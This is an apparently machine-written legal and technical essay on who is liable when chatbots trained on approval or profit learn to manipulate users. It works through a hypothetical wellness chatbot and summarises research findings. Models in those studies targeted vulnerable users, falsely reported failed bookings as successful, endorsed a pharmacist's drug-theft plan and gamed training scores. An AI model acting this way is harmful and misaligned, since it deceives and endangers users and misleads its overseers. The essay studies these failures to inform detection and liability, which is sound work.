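# Liability for Manipulation That AI Systems Learn Without Being Told To

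## The problem, the parties and the kinds of liability

Liability for learned manipulation concerns who should pay when an AI system manipulates someone, harm follows, and nobody at the companies behind the system planned it. Most chatbots and recommendation systems get their behaviour from optimization, which adjusts a model step by step so that its outputs score higher on some measure. The measure is often users' approval, the time they spend, or what they buy. Such feedback is gameable, meaning that a system can raise its score in ways that harm the people giving the feedback.

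Tort law governs when one private party must compensate another for harm, outside any contract. Courts have so far examined few claims over AI harms of any kind, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Lawyers therefore mostly argue by extending older rules, which were developed for careless conduct, defective goods, dangerous animals and explosives.

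### Manipulation, persuasion and error

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, where honest argument leads people to beliefs they endorse as their own. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), persuasion works only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

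Suppose a chatbot tells a user that her tablets often cause weight gain, points her to the trial that found this, and suggests she ask her doctor about alternatives. That is persuasion, even if she changes her treatment. If the chatbot tells a lonely user that it understands her as her doctor never will, and that she no longer needs the tablets, it is manipulating her. Manipulation doesn't require lying. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened. Coercion differs from manipulation because it leaves a person's judgement intact and removes all but one acceptable option.

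Plain error can do just as much damage as manipulation. A chatbot that confuses milligrams with micrograms may kill somebody. But that mistake doesn't raise the system's score, and it affects whoever happens to ask about doses. Manipulation that a system learned from feedback survived training because it raised the score, and it will appear wherever it continues to do so. Carroll and colleagues draw a similar line between a system that behaves manipulatively by chance, say while trying out random actions, and one that does so systematically.

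They also found no agreed definition of manipulation by AI. They sort the proposed definitions by four elements (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and run into difficulties with each. A narrower working definition is enough for questions of liability. Learned manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness, and that a system learned to exert through training although nobody specified it. This definition leaves out intent because it is hard to say who acted deliberately when the manipulation was learned. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, write of "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason.

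### Why the missing intention matters

Some of the oldest legal remedies against manipulation depend on the manipulator's state of mind. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on how English private law treats AI harms. According to the law firm Freshfields's summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks a chatbot's false statements could amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. A company that merely trained its chatbot for good ratings intended neither, though it would meet the first condition if it was reckless.

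Proving that an AI system intended to manipulate someone would not by itself help the victim. AI systems have no legal personality in English law, so a chatbot cannot be a defendant whatever its intentions, and its intentions are not automatically those of the company that runs it. There is also no agreed way to measure a system's intent. Carroll and colleagues, who make this point, suggest that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.

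Only some rules against manipulation require intent. Carroll and colleagues point out that US law on market manipulation requires it but UK law does not. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This ban does not by itself compensate anyone who is harmed.

Without intent, the usual ground for blaming someone is that they should have foreseen the harm. That is also hard to establish when a system learns to manipulate people through training. The company chose the measure that the system was optimized for, but it did not choose manipulation as the means, and the manipulation may have occurred in only a small share of conversations, which no employee read. The company can truthfully say that nobody there imagined it. The injured person can reply that anyone who trains a system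 to please people should expect it to find bad ways of pleasing them.

### The wellness chatbot case

The rules can be compared by applying them to the same hypothetical case. A developer (the company that trains the underlying model) licenses a general-purpose language model to other firms. A deployer (the company that offers a product built on such a model) uses it to make a wellness chatbot with a million users and retrains the chatbot every week on their thumbs-up ratings.

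The chatbot learns to encourage people to stop taking their medication. It does this only with the 2% of users who are emotionally dependent on it, which is still about 20,000 people. Nobody at either company asked for this behaviour, and the standard tests look clean. Four people come to harm:

- User A stops taking medication and ends up in hospital.
- User B spends $3,000 on a coaching plan that the chatbot talked B into buying.
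- User C suffers distress, but has no diagnosed illness.
- D has never used the product. A's car hits D after A has stopped the medication.

D is a bystander, and bystanders matter because they never accepted terms of service, saw a warning, or had a chance to close the app.

The split between developer and deployer also matters. The developer knows how it trained the original model but may never see the weekly ratings, while the deployer has the ratings but may understand little about the model. According to Freshfields, the taskforce thinks careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more readily held liable for foreseeable harm. Companies that make general-purpose models are usually less exposed, at least where the harm comes from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use. This suggests that the deployer is more exposed here, since a wellness chatbot is a narrow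 application and the deployer did the retraining. But the developer may also be exposed, because a company that licenses a model for further training on approval ratings may have a fair idea of what can go wrong.

### What an injured person has to prove

In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person (the claimant or plaintiff) must prove four elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link, and damage. American courts divide causation in two, so *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five.

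Duty concerns whether the defendant had to take care towards the victim. According to Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, software developers' two main duties are to build reliable software and to give users adequate instructions for relying on it. A deployer's duty depends more on its relationship with the victim, but deployers also have a general duty of reasonable care wherever there is a risk of physical harm to others. D, who has no relationship with either company, would have to rely on that general duty. B can't rely on it because B lost only money.

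Breach means falling short of reasonable care. In the wellness chatbot case, the argument would be about conduct such as training on raw ratings each week without first checking what kind of replies had earned them.

To prove factual causation, A must show that A would have stayed on the medication without the chatbot. Proof that the chatbot used manipulative techniques won't be enough. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants, and the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Legal causation, which American lawyers call proximate cause, requires the harm to be close enough to the careless conduct for liability to be fair. A's decision to stop the tablets, and then A's driving, came between the deployer's training run and D's injuries.

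B's and C's claims are weakest on damage. Negligence law sometimes refuses compensation for purely economic loss, and product liability consistently does, as Herbosch notes. C's distress falls short of the "medically recognised damage to psychological health" that the EU's new product liability directive covers, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it disregards a person's capacity to decide for themselves, but it may or may not cause outcome harm, an actual change for the worse. The chatbot may have done process harm to all 20,000 dependent users, but tort law gives most of them nothing unless they also suffered outcome harm of a recognised type.

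### The kinds of liability

Under fault-based liability, or negligence, a defendant pays only if the claimant shows that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. This is the default rule in American and English law. If both companies in the wellness chatbot case took reasonable care, all four victims lose under this rule.

Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Strict liability applies only in particular situations, three of which have some bearing on AI.

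Product liability makes commercial sellers responsible for injuries caused by a defect in a product's design, manufacture or accompanying information. The claimant has to show the defect, and an occasional bad output is not automatically one. Some legal systems allow a development risk defence, which frees a producer from liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Whether a chatbot counts as a product depends on the jurisdiction. The new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. The UK taskforce expects the British statute to cover AI mainly where it is built into physical goods. Where the statute does not apply and nobody was at fault, an English victim bears the loss.

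Keeper liability falls on whoever owns or controls an animal. It applies from the start for wild animals such as tigers, but for ordinary domestic animals it generally requires a known propensity, meaning a dangerous tendency of that particular animal that the keeper knew of or had reason to know of. The analogy to chatbots is interesting because a dog, too, can learn to do harm that its owner never taught it.

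Liability for an abnormally dangerous activity applies to those who do something uncommon that remains highly risky even when done carefully. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. The claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless.

Foresight matters under strict liability as well as negligence. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) defines negligence, product liability and liability for abnormally dangerous activities in one sentence each, and uses the word "foreseeable" in all three. The word limits the injuries a careful person must prevent, the uses of a product for which its seller is liable, and the harms for which someone carrying out a dangerous activity, such as blasting, is liable. Where liability for an animal depends on its known propensity, that knowledge is also a form of foresight, about one animal. Abungu rightly cautions that foreseeability does not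 have the same structural role in product liability as in negligence. Still, moving a case from one rule to another changes what someone must have foreseen more often than it removes the need for foresight.

### How specific must the foresight be?

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected that kind of harm. The answer depends on how broadly that kind is described. Abungu predicts that plaintiffs will describe the risk in general terms, while defendants will describe the particular chain of events and call it too remote or too novel.

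The narrowest description of the wellness chatbot case is that the chatbot would urge emotionally dependent users, and no others, to stop their medication. Because the tests were clean, both companies could plausibly deny having foreseen that. Proving that they did foresee it would not help B, who fell for a sales pitch. A broader description is that a chatbot retrained on approval would learn to exploit vulnerable users in some harmful way. This covers both A and B, and the companies would find it much harder to deny having foreseen it. The widest description is only that such systems are dangerous and will injure somebody somehow, which almost no developer could claim not to have foreseen.

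Herbosch holds that negligence requires foresight of a category of harm, not of the precise harm. The UK taskforce takes a similar position on AI that acts autonomously, saying that developers or deployers would very probably be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Herbosch's confidence rests partly on the outdated premise that AI systems perform specific tasks whose failures are easy to list. The failures of a chatbot that talks to a million people about their lives are not easy to list, and Herbosch concedes that more general systems might make even the category of harm unpredictable. Abungu, writing about autonomous agents, would define foreseeable harm more broadly when courts decide whether a duty exists. In Abungu's view, judges should treat it as foreseeable that such agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and leave the details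 to the jury.

How broadly courts describe the risk can change within a single lawsuit. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent, because breach depends on the risks they created, not the injury that resulted. When deciding proximate cause, though, most American courts look at the specific injury to the specific plaintiff, and a claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the person hurt was unforeseeable. The deployer might therefore be careless under a broad description of the risk and still owe D nothing under a narrow one.

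Before the developer or the deployer has to pay, must it have foreseen the exact trick, the kind of behaviour, or only that such systems are dangerous?

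## How training for approval or profit produces manipulation nobody asked for

What a company could have foreseen depends partly on how the manipulation comes about. Training can produce manipulation whenever a model's replies vary and the manipulative ones happen to score higher.

### Rewarding whatever scored well

A language model assigns probabilities to possible replies and draws one of them, so its answer to the same question can vary. In training on feedback, the model produces a batch of replies, people or another model score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable and replies like the low-scoring ones less probable. The adjusted model then produces the next batch.

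Suppose the wellness chatbot's dependent users ask whether they can skip their tablets. At first, 99% of the replies urge caution and 1% encourage skipping. Users give the cautious reply a thumbs-up half the time and the encouraging one 90% of the time. If the deployer retrains the model each week to imitate the replies that got a thumbs-up, the odds of an encouraging reply start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 every week. After eight weeks, encouraging replies slightly outnumber cautious ones, and after ten weeks they make up 78%. Real training is noisier, and companies usually penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point, which slows the change.

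Written as a formula, the training looks for the model π that maximises

*J*(π) = E[ *F*(*y*, *h*(*y*)) ]

Here *y* is a reply from the model, *h*(*y*) is the user's state of mind after reading it, *F* is the feedback the user then gives, and E stands for the average over users and replies. A reply can raise *F* by being more useful, or through *h*, for instance by making a user believe that a failed booking went through, or feel that only the chatbot understands her. Both count equally towards *J*. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with causal diagrams, in which a system has an incentive to influence a person if a path runs from the system's action through that person to the score. They add that an incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the system may have too little data or training to learn it, or too little power over people for influencing them to be worthwhile.

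The formula also explains why rarity gives little protection. With 2% of users dependent, it splits into two parts:

*J* = 0.98 × *J*(other users) + 0.02 × *J*(dependent users)

If the model can tell from the conversation which kind of user it has, training can raise the second part without changing the first. The week-by-week calculation above does not include the share of dependent users. A small share means fewer examples and slower learning, but if 20,000 dependent users each ask once a week, the first week alone produces about 180 encouraging replies with a thumbs-up.

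### The experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, first showed this in realistic chatbot settings. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training, and trained it further in four kinds of conversation, which they call environments:

- In therapy-talk, users describe a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence and reward encouragement to carry on.
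- In booking-assistance, the model tries to book a flight, hotel, table or ticket. The booking software returns an error, which the user can't see.
- In action-advice, users ask whether to do something harmful for the first time. One of the eight topics was neglecting medication.
- In political-questions, users ask about a contested issue in a way that gives away their own view.

A second language model stood in for the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round the researchers sampled 160 conversations, treated the ten best-rated as thumbs-up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs-down, and trained the first model on those twenty. They repeated this with each new version until the ratings stopped rising.

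Before this training, the model behaved well in nearly all the conversations, apart from some action-advice ones and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In booking-assistance conversations, the model learned to report failed bookings as successful, to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In action-advice conversations, it left out the drawbacks, and the simulated users became much more likely to take the harmful action. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely.

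These results assume that every user rewards bad advice, which is implausible for therapy. So the researchers made only some of the therapy-talk users gameable. Background notes visible to the model described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. With just 2% of users gameable, the model still learned to encourage that 2% while giving everyone else proper advice. (The wellness chatbot case takes its 2% from here.)

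The notes didn't have to mention gullibility. In one variant, half the users were gameable, and their only other difference from the rest was that they preferred red to blue. The model learned the bad behaviour faster in this variant. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model could distinguish users only by the rest of the conversation. It still did so, though badly. Its conversations were harmful 75% of the time with gameable users and 20% of the time with the others.

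The researchers ran the trained models through two public tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Scores often changed little, even when every user in training had been gameable. The scores of the model trained with 2% gameable users matched the original model's. That is what one would expect if the tests contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

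Attempts to prevent the harm also had limited success. Mixing standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In booking-assistance, it stopped the false reports of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The screening model had difficulty identifying this as harmful, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors. In therapy-talk, the screening caught the flagrant cases, but borderline ones got through, and the model learned from them to encourage people.

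When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), by contrast, bidding agents that had improved through repeated rounds wrote that they had deceived the other side and that this was necessary to maximise profit. Neither result is strong evidence about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

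### Larger models and real people

Williams and colleagues set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. Their booking software consistently failed, and in action-advice the harmful choice led to better ratings later in the conversation. No real person took part. The main model had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion.

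The effect of model size on harm depends on the environment. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same environments. In therapy-talk, the larger models became less harmful (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84) because they found safer ways to please gameable users. They became more harmful in action-advice (+0.81) and political-questions (+0.72). The researchers attribute the reversal to features such as whether the instructions cast the model as a therapist, and whether signs of vulnerability are explicit or the model has to infer them. A wellness chatbot has a therapist-like role but may well have to infer who is vulnerable, so these results don't settle whether a larger one would be more or less harmful.

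The training method also matters. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt at a time, so a model could learn only from things it said fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the highest- and lowest-rated conversations from a large pool, so even a rare harmful reply can enter the training data if it earns a high rating. A deployer that retrains on the best-rated replies from a million users is doing something closer to the second method.

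*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a live product. The researchers, who work at Meta, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly to win heart reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They used a million past conversations to build a second model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart, and combined its predictions with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on real users, each with at least a million prompts. The version trained with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them, but its helpfulness fell by 16% and its safety score also dropped.

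People often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and this version learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye turn after turn. This is hardly manipulation, but the predictor of hearts also gave justified refusals lower scores, and filtering the data barely helped. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where one would look for dependent users.

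*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training could make models up to 51% more persuasive. Where training increased persuasiveness, the models' claims also became less accurate, though the researchers had asked only for persuasion.

### Sales, votes and profits

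A company can also train a model directly on the outcome it wants, such as sales or votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They told the models to stay truthful. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between two texts, and the model trained on the winner. In a second method, which worked better on average, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the second method's gains, in percentage points above the 50% of contests a model would win against an equal opponent.

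| Task and model | Gain over the untrained model | Texts with false or misleading claims, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
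| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In the social media task, posts that encouraged harmful behaviour also became more common, by 16.3% for Qwen and 39.8% for Llama.

The relative changes look dramatic partly because the starting rates are low. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose 39.6%, from about nine in 1,024 to about thirteen. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but in both pairs the gain and the harm come from different training runs. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric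 increased again, but election disinformation on average did not. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The training therefore did make the pitches more persuasive, though the test can't establish whether false claims were the reason.

Bargaining allows a cleaner measurement, because the researchers know the price at which each side would walk away. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model purely on the profit it made as a buyer or a seller. It struck better deals and became less honest. On a scale from 0 to 4, scored by another model, honesty fell by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. In one version the average price was higher than the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by making a deal, much as B does with the coaching plan. Dishonest messages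 can't fully explain the higher prices, because the trained sellers still got them when the researchers suppressed the messages and left only the offers, though they closed far fewer deals.

*EvoEmo* (2025) describes similar tactics, such as inventing another interested buyer, in seller agents selected for the final price, and calls them "a predictable outcome". Claimants' lawyers are likely to cite that phrase. Defendants can answer with *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), where training that favoured the company did not significantly increase deception and training for honesty reduced it. That experiment used a lightweight training technique, but so did El and Zou, so the technique alone doesn't explain the difference. Training for profit or approval often makes models less honest, but not always, and nobody can yet predict by how much.

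### Four times at which a system can acquire a strategy

Manipulative strategies can enter a system at four different times, and control over them is divided.

The earliest stage is pre-training, when the developer teaches the model to predict huge amounts of existing text. Nobody rates anything yet. But Carroll and colleagues point out that people's writing includes sales patter, guilt trips and propaganda, and a model that learns to imitate it learns those too. The developer chooses the text, though no one could read it all.

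The developer then trains the model to be useful before releasing it, often on ratings from paid annotators or other models. The mechanism is the same as with user feedback. Williams and colleagues mention concurrent work by Jiaxin Wen and others in which models learned to mislead human annotators about whether answers were correct. An important difference is that the model normally has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's rating comes with a whole conversation, and sometimes with stored notes about the user.

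Whoever holds the user ratings and can adjust the model controls retraining on live user data. Meta does both, as does the deployer in the wellness chatbot case. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding assistant and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the company had been discarding those examples instead of counting them as failures. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Monitoring revealed the second behavior, and the company changed the scoring to stop both.

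Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because people trying to get something done won't put up with it. That is plausible for programmers, who can see whether their code works. But a dependent user who is glad to hear that she can stop her tablets gives a thumbs-up, and the deployer gets no complaint to investigate. Ratings can hide the problem they cause, as OpenAI found with the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This pattern fits their results but doesn't prove that the training was the cause.

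Finally, a system can adapt during a conversation or through stored memory, even if the underlying model doesn't change. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that as users kept objecting over ten turns, models became more likely to adopt their opinion and to put their immediate wants above their long-term goal. Memory can make this worse. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, although a failure rate of about 30% remained. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout.

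The developer, deployer and user share control over this last kind of adaptation. The developer's training determines how readily the model gives way, the deployer decides what to store and what instructions to add, and the user steers the conversation, usually without knowing the effect. Only the model's readiness to exploit what a user reveals counts as learned manipulation, and only to the extent that it came from training.

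In the wellness chatbot case, the deployer's weekly retraining is the obvious cause of the manipulation. But training on ratings mostly strengthens replies that the model already gives occasionally, or replies close to them, and the 1% of encouraging replies in the worked example came from the developer's model. Eshuijs and colleagues found that a model's existing safety training limits what it picks up when it learns from its own replies. The developer can therefore make training on the deployer's ratings less dangerous by making these encouraging replies rarer before it licenses the model.

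## What developers can detect before and after release

A developer that wants to make encouraging replies rarer has to find them first. This depends partly on arithmetic and partly on being able to recognise a harmful reply.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of conversations, and each test conversation is an independent draw. The chance that *n* conversations in a row fail to show it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% probability of seeing it at least once, that chance must fall to 5%, which gives

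*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For rare behaviours this is roughly 3/*p*.

In the wellness chatbot case, assume the chatbot encourages people to stop their medication in 30% of conversations with dependent users and never with anyone else. Dependent users are 2% of all users, so if everyone talks to the chatbot equally often, the behaviour occurs in 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% of all conversations.

| How the company tests | Share of conversations with the behaviour | Conversations needed |
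|---|---|---|
| Random sample of users' conversations | 0.6% | 498 |
| Testers who play dependent users | 30% | 9 |
| Questions with no sign of dependence | 0% | No number is enough |

Both 9 and 498 are small numbers of conversations. One person could hold nine in an afternoon, and a company with a million users collects 498 in minutes. Dependent users probably talk to the chatbot more than others do, so random sampling would need even fewer than 498. But a tester has to think of playing a dependent user, and a company has no user conversations to sample before launch. The standard tests in the wellness chatbot case show no problem because they belong in the last row, and running more of them would not help.

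The number of test conversations needed to detect the behaviour also changes over time. In the worked example of weekly retraining, only 1% of replies to dependent users are encouraging at the start, so testers who play dependent users would need 299 conversations, and random sampling would take almost 15,000. Eight weeks later, about half of those replies are encouraging, and five conversations with a dependent persona are enough. The behaviour is therefore hardest to detect early, when detecting it would do the most good, and developers can infer little from a clean test at launch about the version running two months later.

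In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a method that reduces the need for large samples. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. Their examples included dangerous chemistry and power-seeking. But the method can only extrapolate from the kinds of query in the test, so a deployer whose test set leaves out dependent users would still get no warning.

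### Recognising a harmful reply

The formula assumes that whoever reads a harmful conversation notices the harm. No company can have people read every conversation, so a second language model usually grades the transcripts. A grader that checks for insults, dangerous instructions or false statements may well pass a reply like "I'm proud of you for listening to your own body."

If the grader recognises half the harmful conversations, the number of conversations needed roughly doubles, to 998 random ones or 19 with dependent personas. If it recognises none, the last row of the table applies. If it recognises half but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, then out of 100,000 random conversations it would flag 300 harmful ones and 994 harmless ones, and somebody would have to sort them.

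Akbulut and colleagues published error rates for an AI judge that looks for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples, but on a second set of mostly borderline cases it agreed with lay raters only 57.3% of the time. The lay raters may also have been wrong. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the hard cases agreed slightly more with the AI judge than with the lay raters, though their agreement with either was close to chance. There may be no settled answer about whether borderline cases are manipulative.

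### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI missed this kind of problem in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI gave its own account in two posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

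The update then went through the usual checks. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, though they also covered topics such as suicide and health. Nothing in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company was researching emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good test results and released the update.

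OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. The model was validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

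OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B tests were weak evidence because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had trained the model to earn. A good result was likely whether the model had become more useful or only more flattering. OpenAI had not tested the update for sycophancy, although researchers were already using public tests for it in 2024. The company promised to add such tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

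This update made the model more flattering towards users in general, so a weekend of monitoring was enough to detect the change. If it had affected only 2% of users, the same monitoring might have missed it.

### Benchmarks and simulated users

Companies now have many more tests to choose from. *CogManip* (2026) compares 13 models across 1,000 scenarios covering 15 manipulation strategies, with a language model playing the user and an AI as judge. Results vary widely across scenarios and strategies, so a model with a good average may still do badly on a particular scenario or strategy.

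*CoMPASS* (2026), which is closer to the wellness chatbot, measures how far a model goes along with a user who tries to form a personal bond with it. Four invented users each follow five patterns of escalation over up to 12 turns. The test runs each combination five times on each of eight models, for a total of 800 conversations. With only five runs per combination, it has a 17% chance of missing misbehavior that occurs in 30% of a model's conversations with one kind of user following one pattern.

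Both benchmarks start from a list of possible failures. *SimAI* (2026) instead uses simulated vulnerable users to search for failures automatically, and it found harmful advice, sycophancy and uncritical agreement with delusions. Some of the tests deliberately attacked the models, so the results are better evidence of which failures can happen than of how often they do.

Anthropic offers a free tool called Petri that makes such tests easy to run. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. The deployer in the wellness chatbot case would need little more than a paragraph about a lonely user who is tired of taking her tablets. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates any documents or software the scenario needs, and probes for the behaviour. A judge model scores the transcript. According to Anthropic, testing a hypothesis takes only minutes of hands-on effort. Petri's first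 trial tested 14 models on 111 scenarios, with separate scores for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Audit scores depend heavily on the set-up. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test coding assistants and varied the resources available to the auditor. One of the behaviours it scored was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. When the auditor could look at a real codebase for inspiration, the average reward-hacking score for one pairing of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. When the auditor had transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour and a summary of the test they came from, the score for another pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1, and most of that rise remained when the auditor had only the summary.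 Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy, and the three AI judges agreed only moderately with one another.

A low score may mean that the auditor didn't think of the right approach. A high score is more informative because someone can check it by reading the transcript. Anthropic similarly says that individual cases of bad behaviour are informative whatever the summary scores.

Many tests also bypass the product people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares models reached through the API, the connection programmers use, with the chat apps, which testers almost never examine. An app can add its own instructions and memory. In the wellness chatbot case, the app also runs on a model that the deployer has retrained, so the developer's results for the original model might not apply to it, even if they are accurate.

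### Studies with human participants

Tests with simulated users can't show whether a real person would stop taking tablets. Google DeepMind's nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues come closer because they tested people. Participants gave their opinion on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then gave it again after either discussing the topic with Gemini 3 Pro or reading information cards. They could also act on their opinion, for instance by giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

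In one group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. In another, it had the hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone. The researchers used an AI judge to count cues in the conversations about policy, the only topic on which they had validated it. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies in the first group and 8.8% in the second. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, so tests with simulated users may give very different results from tests with real people.

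The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where the information cards alone were unusually persuasive. Results from one domain did not predict the others, and participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. Counting cues can also mislead, because appeals to fear and guilt, two of the most frequent cues, were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while maligning other people and sowing doubt about outside sources were associated with more. A monitor that flags guilt trips might miss a chatbot that undermines the user's trust in their doctor.

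The researchers couldn't ethically expose anyone to real harm, so the supplements were fictitious. They did not look specifically at vulnerable groups, and they did not study mental health or companionship. The model was also instructed to pursue its goal, whereas the wellness chatbot learned its behaviour through training. A deployer reassured by the weak results on health would have been relying on studies of different people in a different situation.

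### Models that recognise tests

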